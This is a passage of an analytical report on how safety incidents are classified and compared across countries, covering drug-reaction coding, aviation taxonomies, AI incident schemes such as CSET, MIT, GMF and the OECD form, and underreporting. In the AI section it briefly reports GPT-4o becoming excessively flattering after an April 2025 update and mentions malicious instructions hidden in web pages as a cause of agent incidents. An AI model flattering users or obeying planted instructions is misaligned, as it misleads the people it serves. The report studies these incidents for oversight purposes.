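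Many researchers take the narrower approach. Freppel and colleagues reviewed 22 published studies of medicines and lung disease. Half of the studies searched by preferred term, often just "interstitial lung disease". Only six checked whether different analysis choices, such as leaving out Japanese reports, changed their results. None discussed how the coding had changed over the years.

National differences in the choice of terms predate MedDRA. A 2005 study of WHO-ART reports found that France and Japan preferred "interstitial pneumonia", while English-speaking countries used "pneumonia" more broadly. This difference remains after twenty years of MedDRA.

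The choice of term also depends on who writes the report. Patients and other non-professionals used "pneumonitis" in 63% of their nivolumab reports, while almost all reports of "immune-mediated lung disease" came from health professionals. A country where many patients submit reports will therefore have a different mix of terms from one where doctors write most of them.

Freppel and colleagues did not reread the cases, so they can't say which term was right or how much of the national difference comes from coding. Doctors in different countries may also diagnose the disease differently or see different patients.

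Differences like these are easy to mistake for biological ones. *A study of the regional differences in propacetamol-related adverse events* (Jeong, Bea and colleagues, 2022) compared Asian and European reports on an injectable painkiller. Among the five kinds of reaction it examined, injection site reactions made up 92.5% of the total in Asia and 27.5% in Europe, and Asia had no reports of thrombosis or of contact dermatitis and eczema. The team suggested that ethnic differences might be responsible, but acknowledged that the reporting systems might be too. Coding could also be part of the explanation, since one coder might record a rash around the needle as an injection site reaction and another as dermatitis. Physicians wrote 71% of the European reports but only 35% of the Asian ones, and Europe withdrew the medicine in 2009, before reporting became common. These other possible explanations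 make the reports weak evidence of an ethnic difference.

### Do aviation's coders agree?

The best way to measure consistency is to give several coders the same reports and compare their answers. In aviation, researchers have mostly done this for the human causes of an event, using the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS). Olsen (2011), in *Coding ATC incident data using HFACS*, tested it on military air traffic control incidents and found low agreement, both among controllers and among human factors specialists. However, *Assessment of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS)* (2016) found the scheme reliable, with coders agreeing slightly better with their own earlier answers than with one another.

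These results don't transfer directly to the CAST/ICAO categories. Agreement on those categories is probably higher, because it's easier to agree that an aircraft hit a bird than that poor supervision contributed to a crash.

One way to improve agreement is to remove distinctions that coders can't apply reliably. For *Development of a Taxonomy of Causal Contributors*, Krokos and Baker (2005) began with about 300 causes of incidents that airline pilots might report. They merged "ATC communication error", "ATC miscommunication" and "ATC communication too fast" into one cause, and cut the whole list to 94. Pilots then sorted those causes into groups, from which Krokos and Baker derived seven broad categories.

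Another way is to write rules for coders. Krastins, who worked at EASA, warned that without them a record would depend heavily on who entered it. His guide has 17 "golden rules", the first of which is to read the definitions. It also distinguishes "unknown", which means someone looked for the information and established that it could not be obtained, from a blank field, which means nobody has finished looking or the information isn't available yet. The Network of Analysts' *ECCAIRS Coding Guidance* (2022) now covers the fields that EU law makes mandatory, though its stated aim is only a "gradual harmonization" of data quality.

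A panel of experts checks the data for ICAO's global statistics. The panel meets every February to review the previous year's accidents and serious incidents (ICAO, 2023). It adds accidents that states failed to report, asks the states concerned to verify them, and revisits accidents in the category "unknown" when investigators learn more. According to ICAO's *Updates on Annex 13 and Doc 9756 Amendments* (2021), the panel rarely received incident data directly from states in the Asia-Pacific region and relied mostly on manufacturers, international organisations and the media.

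ICAO's accident figures are comparable largely because one panel classifies every accident. That is feasible with 85 accidents a year, but VigiBase grew by roughly 200,000 reports a month between March 2024 and the end of 2025, far too many for a panel to read.

### What a crosswalk loses

When countries keep their own categories, a table called a crosswalk can map one taxonomy's categories onto another's. ICAO built one in the Asia-Pacific region, where the bodies that monitor airspace had their own categories. Mapping them onto the CAST/ICAO list let analysts use the monitoring data to study the risk of mid-air collisions.

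Crosswalks lose information when several categories map onto one. Suppose three countries record every collision between an aircraft and a bird, a land animal or a vehicle. Country A has a separate category for each. Country B combines birds and land animals, and country C combines land animals and vehicles.

| Collision with | Country A | Country B | Country C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bird | 200 | 260, including land animals | 210 |
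| A land animal | 30 | Included with birds | 45, including vehicles |
| A vehicle | 10 | 8 | Included with land animals |
| Total | 240 | 268 | 255 |

To compare A with B, an analyst adds A's bird and land animal collisions together, which gives 230 animal collisions, compared with 260 in B. This comparison is fair if the definitions otherwise match. A and B can also be compared on vehicles, but not on birds, because B's data doesn't show how many of its 260 animal collisions involved birds.

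Splitting B's figure in the same proportion as A's, which would give B about 226 bird collisions, assumes that the two countries have the same mix of animals. That mix is part of what the analyst wanted to find out.

Country A's figures are also comparable with country C's, with 40 collisions on the ground in A and 45 in C. But B and C can compare only their totals, 268 and 255, because their categories partly overlap. Each country that joins the pool with its own categories can reduce what all the countries can compare.

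A crosswalk can also hide a trend. If land animal collisions in A doubled to 60 and bird collisions fell to 170, the combined figure would still be 230. Someone using the shared categories would see no change, even though A's airports had a growing problem with their fences.

Such a table also doesn't work in reverse, because B's "animal" has no single equivalent in A. This is one reason to build a separate table for each direction, as has been done for MedDRA and SNOMED CT, a vocabulary for patient records. These tables need constant upkeep. Between January 2025 and January 2026, the table from MedDRA to SNOMED CT gained or changed 99 entries and lost 19, according to SNOMED International's *Traceability matrix* (2026).

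### When the vocabulary changes

A taxonomy has to change as new products and new kinds of failure appear, but every change can make this year's figures incomparable with last year's. For example, the CAST/ICAO list had no category for bird strikes until 2008, so coders filed them under "other". The new category also included other wildlife until 2013, when those incidents moved to their own category. A country's recorded bird strikes could therefore have jumped in 2008 and dipped in 2013 without any change in the number of birds hit.

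MedDRA changes every six months. Some updates, such as version 25.1, affect only the two lowest levels (MedDRA MSSO, *What's New MedDRA Version 25.1*, 2022), but analysts usually count terms at the second lowest. For example, "immune-mediated lung disease" first appeared in reports on nivolumab and pembrolizumab in 2019–2020 and later made up as much as 30% of the lung terms in those reports. Anyone tracking only "pneumonitis" might miss these reports and conclude that the medicines had become safer.

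Countries may also switch to a new version of a vocabulary at different times. In its *Guidance on MedDRA version upgrade* (2007), the Danish Medicines Agency asks regulators and companies to coordinate when they switch. The lag is longer in aviation. According to Uniting Aviation's *ECCAIRS 2*, some organisations still run the first version of ECCAIRS, whose taxonomy has not been updated since 2019.

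The simplest way to keep totals comparable after categories change is to add categories together until the old and new totals cover the same events, but this doesn't always work. Before October 2013, a passenger's heart attack counted as a cabin safety event, and since then it has belonged to a new medical category. Adding the two categories together doesn't restore the old series, because the medical category also includes crew illnesses, which the cabin category had left out. The combined figure would rise in 2013 even if illness had not become more common.

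Re-coding the old reports is a more exact repair. CAST/ICAO suggests that users replace "other" with "bird" in their old records wherever a bird strike occurred. They need the original descriptions to do this, because the code "other" doesn't show which events involved birds.

At five minutes each, reading the descriptions in the 144,366 lung reports would take about 12,000 hours, or seven years of full-time work for one person. Software could do much of it, but Freppel and colleagues warn that AI trained on past coding could learn its biases. The descriptions also have to reach the pool in a usable form. Krastins advised coders to leave out names and flight numbers, so that authorities could share the text more easily, and to add a short English summary if the report was in another language.

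### A full taxonomy or a small core?

Hospital incidents are even harder to compare across countries than airline incidents, because they range from falls to operations on the wrong patient, and because countries built their own reporting systems before anyone tried to combine them. To address this, the WHO developed the Minimal Information Model for Patient Safety and published a user guide for it in 2016. The model covers the patient, the time and place, the things or people involved, the type of incident, the outcome, what staff did afterwards and the reporter's role, along with a free-text description. Countries can collect much more for their own purposes.

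This fixes the questions that every report should answer, but not all of the possible answers. If one country has ten types of incident and another has fifty, they still need a crosswalk for incident type, but that is one item to map instead of hundreds.

The OECD's GlobalRecalls portal, which opened in 2012, has even looser requirements for its members. It lists product recalls from different countries on one searchable website, so an importer in Canada can check whether Australia has recalled a particular heater. The countries don't need to agree on how dangerous a product must be before they recall it, so the portal is useful for warning people about products but not for comparing countries.

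Aviation has a full taxonomy, but when states were slow to send data, ICAO's Asia-Pacific office proposed a much smaller form. It is a spreadsheet with 17 columns, including the date, aircraft, category, damage, number of deaths and a short narrative. A small authority could fill in a row without training in ECCAIRS.

The main argument for a full taxonomy is that analysts can merge detailed categories later but can't split broad ones, as with country B's animals. Detail also helps them notice new patterns, such as one unusual kind of lung damage from one medicine. But these benefits depend on coders choosing the detailed terms consistently. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) argues in *Occurrence category taxonomy and terminology* that a relatively simple scheme "greatly increases the quality" of the data. Even so, its *SIIMS Occurrence Type Coding Manual* (2014) was 161 pages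 long, although it was for the bureau's own trained staff in one country.

A small set of mandatory fields seems the better starting point for countries that are only beginning to share reports, provided that each report also includes the original description and the version of the categories used. Mandatory fields can work on a large scale. The European Commission found that aviation reports became more complete and of better quality in the first five years of Regulation 376/2014, which made certain fields mandatory, although other parts of the law may have contributed. Detailed categories can be added once there are enough reports to tell which distinctions coders can apply consistently, and analysts can then use the original descriptions to re-code the early cases.

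## Classifying AI incidents

No taxonomy of AI incidents has the standing that MedDRA has in medicine. Research groups, the OECD and the European Commission have each written their own schemes. Some sort incidents by harm and some by cause, while others are forms that list what a report should contain. The AI Incident Database hosts several schemes, and according to its *List of taxonomies*, whoever contributed a scheme remains responsible for it.

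### Sorting incidents by harm

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, developed its AI Harm Framework while annotating about 100 incidents. *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023) defines AI harm as harm, or a reasonable chance of harm, to a person, place or thing that is directly linked to an AI system's behaviour. The AI doesn't have to be the only cause, but the harm must be one that would not have happened without it. The 2017 crash of a driverless metro train into a wall in Delhi does not qualify, because staff had not applied the brakes after a maintenance check and the train's AI had nothing to do with the crash.

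The framework then separates tangible harm, which an outsider can verify, from intangible harm, such as discrimination or a loss of privacy. It also separates harm that happened from harm that could have happened. If a self-driving car misses a red light because of the angle of the sun and hits a pedestrian, that is a harm event. If the pedestrian jumps clear, it is a near miss, and if the junction is empty, it is a "harm issue".

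Hoffmann and Frase separate tangible harm from intangible harm because people agree more about tangible harm. CSET's annotators disagreed more often about whether intangible harm had occurred. In one case, an AI camera filming a Scottish football match kept following a referee's bald head instead of the ball. Some people would call this a nuisance, while others would say the referee suffered emotional distress. A country whose coders took the second view would record more incidents.

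The other main scheme of this kind is the domain taxonomy of MIT's AI Risk Repository. It has seven domains, such as "misinformation" and "malicious actors", divided into 24 subdomains. Sidhu and colleagues group it with the harm schemes, but some of its domains describe how harm came about. If a fraudster uses a fake video of a chief executive to steal money, one coder could choose "malicious actors" and another "misinformation", and neither choice would show that the harm was financial.

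### Sorting incidents by cause

Outsiders can usually find out what an AI system was for, but they often have to guess why it failed. The Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF) taxonomy handles this by working from the known to the unknown. Pittaras and McGregor (2022), in *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents*, describe the steps:

1. Identify the system's goal, such as translation, from the news reports.
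2. Look up earlier incidents involving systems with the same goal.
3. Use these and expert knowledge to infer the method, such as a particular kind of neural network.
4. Infer the technical cause of the failure, such as biased training data.
5. Mark each label "known" or "potential", and link it to the passages that support it.

Pittaras and McGregor labelled 41 incidents, about 12% of the database at the time, with an average of 1.2 goals, 2.4 methods and 3.8 causes each. They marked 51% of the labels as "potential" rather than known. If all the goals were known, only about 39% of the methods and causes were.

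The second step could also spread early guesses. If the first coders blame translation errors on biased data, later coders will see that explanation when they look up similar cases, and may repeat it. A count of causes could then reflect coders' expectations more than the actual causes.

MIT's causal taxonomy is much simpler. It records whether a human or an AI was the main cause, whether the outcome was intended, and whether the risk arose before or after deployment. These labels are easier to apply, but an engineer can't tell from them what to fix.

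*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) proposes three groups of causes for incidents involving AI agents: system factors, such as training data; contextual factors, such as malicious instructions hidden in a web page; and cognitive errors, such as misunderstanding a request. One incident can involve all three. To tell which apply, an investigator needs activity logs and often the agent's written reasoning. Public databases usually lack these records.

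Even the developer may not be sure what caused an incident. In April 2025, an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering. OpenAI said several changes that had each looked beneficial alone may have caused the problem in combination.

### How the OECD reduced 88 criteria to 29

In *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) set out a form meant for use in any country. They collected 88 candidate criteria from four sources: the AI Incident Database, the OECD's recalls portal, the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor and the OECD's scheme for classifying AI systems. They kept the 10 criteria that appeared in at least three of these sources, then added 19 that they thought supplied essential details the first 10 missed. Because the OECD runs three of the four sources, a criterion could be among the first 10 without appearing in any source outside the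 OECD.

Only seven of the 29 criteria are mandatory:

- a title;
- a description of the incident;
- how the AI system is related to it;
- information about the person submitting the report;
- supporting material;
- severity;
- the type of harm.

The date, the country, and the name and version of the AI system are all optional, so a complete report could omit all of them. Country is optional even though it was one of the 10 recurrent criteria. In medicine, a report isn't valid unless it includes a suspected medicine.

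One reason to require only seven criteria is that anyone may submit a report, and a person harmed by an app may not know which model it runs on. Perset and colleagues let national authorities make more criteria mandatory, but if each authority chooses different ones, only the original seven are sure to be filled in across all the combined reports.

Most of the criteria have fixed answers, which helps comparison if the options are well chosen. One poorly chosen option, in the question about the AI system's role, covers "overreliance and intentional misuse". A report about a doctor who trusted a wrong diagnosis would therefore get the same answer as one about an agency that used face recognition to spy on people, although the first problem calls for better training or warnings and the second for restrictions on use.

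### Where the forms differ

The European Commission has published two incident report templates, one for high-risk systems and one for general-purpose models with systemic risk. CSET's proposal, *AI Incidents* (Dixon and Frase, 2025), sets out what a mandatory report should contain. Sidhu and colleagues compared the Commission's approach with those of the OECD and CSET.

| | European Commission | OECD | CSET |
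|---|---|---|---|
| AI system | EU database number, serial or batch number, software version | How people use the system, its autonomy, links with other systems | Detailed technical documents |
| Cause | Open questions first, with the root cause in the final report | Detailed categories from the start | Detailed categories from the start |
| People affected | Mainly users | Many groups, including children, workers and businesses | Affected individuals and organisations |

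They found gaps in all three areas that a cross-border comparison would depend on. The Commission's form has separate fields for when the incident started, when it ended and when someone detected it, but it doesn't define them. The "end" could be the day the company fixed the system or the day people stopped suffering. It is also unclear how precise the dates must be. An incident that starts in June and is detected in October falls in different quarters depending on which date a country uses.

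The forms differ on causes because there is no agreement on what a report is for. A report can leave the cause open if it only alerts a regulator to a case worth investigating. A report for a database of causes has to state the cause, but a company that must pick a category within days may pick the wrong one.

The Commission's focus on users would leave out many victims, such as pedestrians hit by self-driving cars and people whose faces appear in fake pornographic images.

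Sidhu and colleagues propose their own template, which deals with several of these problems. It defines the end date as the day the system returned to normal, counts affected non-users separately, and lets reporters mark dates and numbers as known, estimated or unknown. However, its form for initial and follow-up reports has no field for the country where the harm occurred, so an authority that wants to share reports abroad would have to add one.

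### One crash under four schemes

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in autonomous mode struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Press reports later that year blamed the software, and police found that the safety operator had probably been streaming a television show. *The Self-Driving Uber That Killed a Pedestrian* (Beene and Levin, 2019) describes documents from federal investigators showing that Uber had not programmed the car to recognise jaywalkers.

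The table classifies the crash under four schemes. The MIT labels come from *Incident 4* in the AI Incident Database, where a machine assigned them. The other entries come from applying each scheme's definitions to the facts above.

| | CSET | MIT domain and causal | GMF | OECD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | Tangible: a death | No harm type; filed under "lack of capability or robustness" | No field | Physical harm, serious incident |
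| AI's role | Directly linked to the death | AI was the main cause | Could not recognise a jaywalker | Direct cause |
| Operator's role | No effect on the result | Not recorded | No field | Human error |
| Stage | Not part of the harm test | After deployment | No field | Optional field for breadth of deployment, including "pilot project" |

All four schemes classify the crash as a failure involving AI, and none classifies it as deliberate. They differ mostly in what they leave out. A search for deaths would find the crash under CSET's scheme but not under MIT's domain taxonomy, which classifies the weakness in the software. A search for inattentive operators would find it only under the OECD's form, which allows several answers about the AI's role, while MIT's causal taxonomy allows only one main cause.

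The MIT label "after deployment" is also debatable. The car was on a public road, but Uber was still testing it. If one country classified road tests as deployment and another didn't, their figures for failures after deployment would differ even if their cars crashed equally often.

### Severity is hard to agree on

The OECD's form has five levels of severity: hazard, serious hazard, incident, serious incident and disaster. This scale combines whether harm occurred with how bad it was or could have been. As a result, a fault that nearly shuts down a national power grid (a serious hazard) ranks below a delivery robot bruising someone's ankle (an incident). Reporters can also select more than one level, so a case may not have a single rating.

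MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* uses a language model to rate every incident separately on 13 kinds of harm, each from negligible to catastrophic. An incident can therefore be rated as causing severe financial harm but negligible physical harm. But "negligible" also covers cases where the reports don't mention that type of harm, so the ratings don't distinguish harmless incidents from poorly described ones. The scale also leaves out standing conditions, because it rates one incident at a time.

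Researchers usually measure how consistently people apply such scales with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Suppose two coders each label 90% of incidents "unintentional" and the rest "intentional". They would agree on 82% of cases by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If they agree on 91%, they are 9 percentage points above chance out of a possible 18, so kappa is 0.5.

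In MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two experts independently coded 10 incidents. Their agreement, measured by weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones, was 0.31 for severity and 0.56 for the level of risk under the EU's AI Act. Ten incidents are too few for a precise estimate, but agreement of 0.31 is a poor basis for any rule that depends on a one-level difference in severity. For example, in the escalation framework described earlier, the difference between levels 3 and 4 can determine whether other countries mobilise.

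Other teams measured higher agreement, though on different questions. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) classifies what organisations did after an incident. For *RiskNet* (2026), experts labelled 2,285 incidents by risk level, cause and domain. *What Comes After Harm?* (2025) covers remedies and the people involved in them, and *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (2024) covers security incidents.

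| Source | What coders classified | Agreement between people | Agreement between people and a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT | Severity | Kappa 0.31 | Several models did at least as well as the people |
| MIT | EU risk level | Kappa 0.56 | Four of eight models did worse than chance at first |
| *When AI Fails, What's Next?* | Responses to incidents | Kappa 0.76 | Kappa 0.84 and 0.88 |
| *RiskNet* | Risk level, cause and domain | Kappa 0.74 | Not comparable |
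| *What Comes After Harm?* | People and organisations involved | 90% | 79% |
| *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* | Security tags | Overlap of 0.71 | Overlap of about 0.55 |

These rows shouldn't be read as a ranking. The 90% and the overlap scores aren't corrected for chance, so they look better than a kappa would. In *RiskNet*, a language model suggested labels before the experts reviewed them, which may have steered both experts towards the same answer. A good average can also hide weak categories. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, the two annotators' kappa was only 0.17 for one type of response, protections against conflicts of interest.

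### Can language models do the coding?

MIT's results suggest that recent models can classify incidents as well as people, but the tests had limitations. MIT compared the models with labels that the two experts had agreed on after discussion, which is an easier test than the experts faced because discussion had already removed some individual mistakes. For the EU risk levels, MIT rewrote the instructions until one model, Claude Opus 4.6, reached the experts' level, but MIT used the same 10 incidents to improve the instructions and to test them. MIT plans a larger study with separate test cases.

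If every country used the same model with the same instructions to classify incidents, their reports would become more comparable even if the model made mistakes, as long as it made the same mistakes everywhere. Its mistakes might differ between countries if, for instance, it understood English reports better than Thai ones. Some models also give more consistent answers than others when rerun. When MIT ran each model three times on the same incidents, Opus 4.6 gave consistent answers 94% of the time on average, compared with 69% for Haiku 4.5, a smaller model.

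Machine labelling has already increased the share of incidents in the AI Incident Database that have labels. Sidhu and colleagues found that none of the taxonomies the database hosts covers all of it, which is certainly true of those that people apply by hand. CSET annotated nearly 300 incidents between June 2022 and June 2024 and then stopped. The database has shown MIT's labels for intent on 988 incidents. But according to MIT's *How is AI harming us?*, MIT's own tracker now classifies 1,600 incidents from the database. That must be all or nearly all of them, since *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) counted 1,460 a few months earlier.

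### One taxonomy or several?

Some people want a single global scheme so that countries can add up their figures. Perset and colleagues argue for a common form now, because aligning national systems after countries build them would be costly and inefficient. Hoffmann and Frase point out that existing databases give very different totals, partly because they define harm differently. Mapping one scheme onto another afterwards loses information, as the bird strike example showed.

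Sidhu and colleagues think this is right for definitions but not for taxonomies. A legal definition determines what a company has to do, so conflicting definitions cause trouble and governments must eventually reconcile them. Different taxonomies describe different aspects of an incident, so the same incident can have one label for harm and another for cause without contradiction. A single scheme may also become outdated. If someone had built one around the AI methods in use before transformers, the type of neural network behind today's chatbots, most incidents would now fall under "other".

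The distinction is sound, but taxonomies can coexist more easily in the AI Incident Database than they could between governments. Anyone can apply a new taxonomy to every incident in the database because all the reports are in one place. In a federated system, each authority may code only its own reports. If France used CSET's categories and Japan used MIT's, nobody could count both countries' incidents under either scheme. Several taxonomies can coexist only if the pool has one shared scheme for each comparison it is meant to support, or keeps the original reports so that someone can code them all again.

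A single taxonomy would also achieve less than its advocates tend to expect. Mengesha and colleagues found 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in the OECD's monitor, more than six times as many incidents as in the AI Incident Database. Using the same categories would not close that gap, because the OECD collects news automatically while the database relies on people to submit it. It also would not change which events each country's law requires companies to report.

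### What a shared record needs

Countries could use the same small set of fields and keep their own categories for everything else. Each requirement below would prevent a specific failure, but each also has a drawback.

| Requirement | Failure it prevents | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| A small mandatory core | Countries fill in different optional fields, so few fields are complete across the pool | The pool lacks details that only some countries need |
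| Separate fields for harm, cause, system and setting | A death appears only as a "lack of robustness" | Coders make four judgements instead of one |
| An explicit "unknown" | Missing information looks like an absence of harm | Reporters may choose it to save time or avoid blame |
| Stated confidence | Analysts count guesses about causes as findings | Coders need a common standard for how sure is sure |
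| The original narrative | Nobody can re-code old cases when the categories change | Removing personal data and trade secrets takes work, and so does translation |
| A model identifier | Failures in different apps look unrelated although they share a model | Someone must run a register, and app makers must reveal their suppliers |
| Version numbers | A new category looks like a new danger | Authorities must keep old definitions and update their software |

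The OECD's seven mandatory criteria are a reasonable start, but the core should also include the date the incident began, the country where harm occurred, and the system and model involved. A form can require these fields without turning away people who don't have the answers if it accepts "unknown" as a response. Sidhu and colleagues require a model's name and version but don't accept "unknown" for either, which could discourage a patient or a teacher from reporting, or lead them to guess.

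Companies may use "unknown" too freely. Initial reports could allow it in almost every field, but a developer's final report would have to replace it or explain how the company had tried to find the answer. Authorities could also publish how often each country's reports contain it. If 60% of one country's reports list the cause as "unknown" and only 10% of another's do, comparing causes between the two countries is of little use.

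Confidence needs more care, because coders can be sure and wrong. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024), which reviews more than 750 incidents, concludes that uncertainty about causes and severity is unavoidable. GMF's "known" and "potential" labels are a simple way to express this uncertainty. Another way is to have several coders label the same case. In *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026), three language models voted on how to classify 6,639 incidents against a list of security weaknesses. Unanimous votes counted as high confidence, and cases where the models could not agree counted as ambiguous. This method costs little, but models trained on similar text may share the same error, so a unanimous vote is weaker evidence than it looks. The models could also choose "out of scope", which, unlike "unknown",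 means that the coder understands the incident and it doesn't belong in the list.

A model identifier would do the most to connect reports from different countries. In the invented dosing case, 80 apps gave children overdoses because of one faulty model. If each report included the identifier, a single search would find all the reports. The identifier has to include the version, since an update may introduce or remove a fault. Identifiers work less well for models that anyone can download and modify, because thousands of altered copies may have no registered version.

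The taxonomy itself needs version numbers too. MIT's severity scale originally had 10 kinds of harm and now has 13, including psychological harm. A country that adopted the new scale a year before its neighbour could seem to have a sudden rise in psychological harm. The AI Incident Database describes MIT's domain taxonomy as having 23 subdomains, while MIT now uses 24. If a language model classifies the incidents, the record should also name the model and the version of its instructions, because changing either can change the labels.

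Some useful information, such as detailed activity logs, should be left out of pooled incident reports. Ezell and colleagues want developers to keep these logs and give them to investigators on request. But the logs can contain users' private messages, and most countries sharing the reports would never need them. A reference to where the logs are held would be enough.

The Uber crash shows how such a record could develop. On the first day, the report would list the date, the place, the car and its software version, one death, a victim who was not a user, and an "unknown" cause. A follow-up later in 2018 could list the software and the inattentive operator as potential causes. After the investigators released their documents in 2019, an update could list the car's inability to recognise jaywalkers as a known cause. Anyone comparing causes across countries could then leave out cases still at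 the first stage, instead of treating an early guess in one country as equal to a finished investigation in another.

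## Why reports go missing, and why the gap differs between countries

A well-designed record is useful only if someone fills it in, and most incidents are never reported. The share that goes unreported varies so much between countries that a country with more harm can easily send fewer reports. Missing reports would matter less for comparisons if every country missed the same share of its incidents.

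### Five factors behind a count

The number of reports that a country contributes to a pool is the product of five factors:

- exposure, such as the number of people using a product;
- the true rate of harm among those users;
- the chance that someone recognises the harm as a possible incident;
- the chance that someone then reports it;
- the chance that the national authority passes the report on to the pool.

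Suppose countries A and B each have 10 million users of the same product.

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 10 million | 10 million |
| Harms per million users | 50 | 100 |
| Harms that occur | 500 | 1,000 |
| Chance of recognition | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Harms that someone recognises | 300 | 300 |
| Chance of a report | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Reports to the national authority | 150 | 60 |
| Chance of being passed on | 1.0 | 0.8 |
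| Reports in the pool | 150 | 48 |

Country B has twice as much harm as country A but looks three times safer, because 70% of harm goes unreported in A and about 95% in B.

An analyst who knew these percentages could calculate the true numbers, but small errors in the percentages would greatly change the results. If the analyst thought B's underreporting was 90%, B's 48 reports would imply 480 harms, slightly fewer than A's 500, and B would still look safer. Applying one worldwide estimate of underreporting to both countries would multiply both counts by the same number, so A would still appear to have three times as much harm.

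### How many drug reactions go unreported

*Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) gives the best-known estimate for medicines. It reviews 37 studies from 12 countries in which researchers searched intensively for drug reactions in hospitals or general practice, then checked how many had reached a reporting system. In the median study, 94% of the reactions had not been reported.

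The spread matters more than the median for comparing countries. The middle half of the studies found underreporting of between 82% and 98%, which means that between two and 18 of every 100 reactions were reported. If two countries differed this much, one would send nine times as many reports as the other about the same amount of harm.

Even serious reactions often go unreported. Hazell and Shakir found that in general practice, the median share of reactions that went unreported was 95% for all reactions and 80% for the more serious ones. In hospitals, the median for serious reactions was still 95%. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening reaction in which large areas of skin detach. Only 4% of 674 episodes had reached the national monitoring programme. The same review cites one Australian centre where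 72% of 81 patients with severe skin reactions had a report. This doesn't show that Australia reports better than Canada, because the Canadian figure covers a whole country and the Australian figure covers one centre.

García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues (2023), in *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals*, reviewed 65 studies from 36 countries to find out why health professionals don't report. Ignorance, which includes not knowing where to report and believing that only serious reactions count, came up in 86% of the studies, and lack of time or interest in 85%. In 45% of the studies, some professionals feared looking foolish if they reported a suspicion, although the rules require only a suspicion. Some also feared lawsuits, a fear that depends partly on their legal protection.

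These percentages are shares of studies, not of doctors. In the studies that mentioned ignorance, an average of 38% of respondents gave it as a reason. That figure is uncertain because none of the 65 studies described the people who didn't answer, and doctors who don't report reactions may also be less likely to answer surveys.

Some reasons for not reporting depend more on the country than on the doctor. In 22 of the studies, reporting forms were unavailable or hard to get, and an average of 37% of respondents said this stopped them from reporting. A country could therefore send fewer reports just because its clinics lack forms.

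### Counting incidents that nobody reported

Intensive searches miss cases too, so researchers sometimes estimate the total from two incomplete lists. The method is called capture-recapture because ecologists developed it to count animals. An ecologist catches some fish, marks them and puts them back, then catches more and counts how many have marks.

Suppose a hospital group has a list of 120 incidents and a regulator has a list of 80, with 24 incidents on both. The hospital list then contains 30% of the regulator's incidents. If the regulator's list is a fair sample of all incidents, the hospital list contains about 30% of all incidents too. Since 120 is 30% of 400, there were about 400 incidents in all. The two lists together contain 176 different incidents, so about 224 are on neither.

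The formula multiplies the sizes of the two lists and divides by the number of incidents they share. *Coverage of the national surveillance system for human Salmonella infections, Belgium, 2016-2020* uses a variant that adds one to each of the three numbers and subtracts one from the result. This variant gives 391 here and still works when the lists share no incidents.

The estimate depends on the lists being independent and on analysts recognising every shared incident. The table shows how the estimate changes when one of these conditions fails. The true total is 400 in every row.

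| What happens | Hospital list | Regulator's list | Shared | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent lists | 120 | 80 | 24 | 400 |
| The regulator copies 16 more incidents from the hospital list | 120 | 96 | 40 | 288 |
| The regulator leaves out 12 incidents because the hospitals already have them | 120 | 68 | 12 | 680 |
| Analysts fail to match 6 shared incidents | 120 | 80 | 18 | 533 |

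Copying makes the estimate too low because the extra overlap makes the hospital list look more complete than it is. The estimate can also be too low without copying if some incidents are easier for both the hospitals and the regulator to find. Suppose 100 of the 400 incidents are severe and 300 are mild. The hospitals record 60% of the severe incidents and 20% of the mild ones, for a total of 120. The regulator records 50% of the severe incidents and 10% of the mild ones, for a total of 80. The lists share 36 incidents, so the estimate is 267 instead of 400. Analysts can fix this by estimating the number of severe and mild incidents separately, which gives the correct figures of 100 and 300, but only if the lists record severity.

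Rey, Gras and colleagues (2022), in *Use of the Capture-Recapture Method to Estimate the Frequency*, applied the method to kidney injuries caused by medicines at a French university hospital in the first half of 2019. They found 445 cases by searching hospital data and reading patients' files. The French pharmacovigilance database had 36 cases from the same hospital and period, 27 of which were also among the 445. This overlap implies a total of about 593 cases, with a 95% confidence interval of 485 to 702. Only 6.1% of that estimated total had reached the national database, although French law requires health professionals to report such reactions.

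The true share may be even lower. Of the cases in the national database, 53% were of the most severe grade, compared with 18% of those found only by the hospital search. If severe cases were also easier to find in the hospital's files, the two lists overlapped more than they would by chance, and the real total was above 593.

Many of the missing reports may be cases where the doctor never suspected a medicine. An expert had gone through each file with a ten-question checklist and included cases where the medicine was only a possible cause. A reminder to report would have made little difference to doctors who suspected nothing. Rey and colleagues also found that 10.5% of injuries that began outside the hospital had reached the database, but only 3.0% of those that began inside it. Reporting at one hospital can therefore vary widely with where the injury started, and a single national figure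 for underreporting hides that variation.

### Which countries' reports reach VigiBase

Reporting to VigiBase is uneven, although the database alone cannot show how much of this is due to underreporting. More than 160 countries had sent reports by the end of 2024, according to *VigiBase*, a profile of the database by Brand and colleagues (2026). But the African Region, home to roughly one in seven of the world's people, accounts for only 1.6% of the reports, excluding those for COVID-19 vaccines, compared with 26.7% for the European Region. Panajotovikj and Mestres calculated these shares and found them in good agreement with Brand and colleagues' profile.

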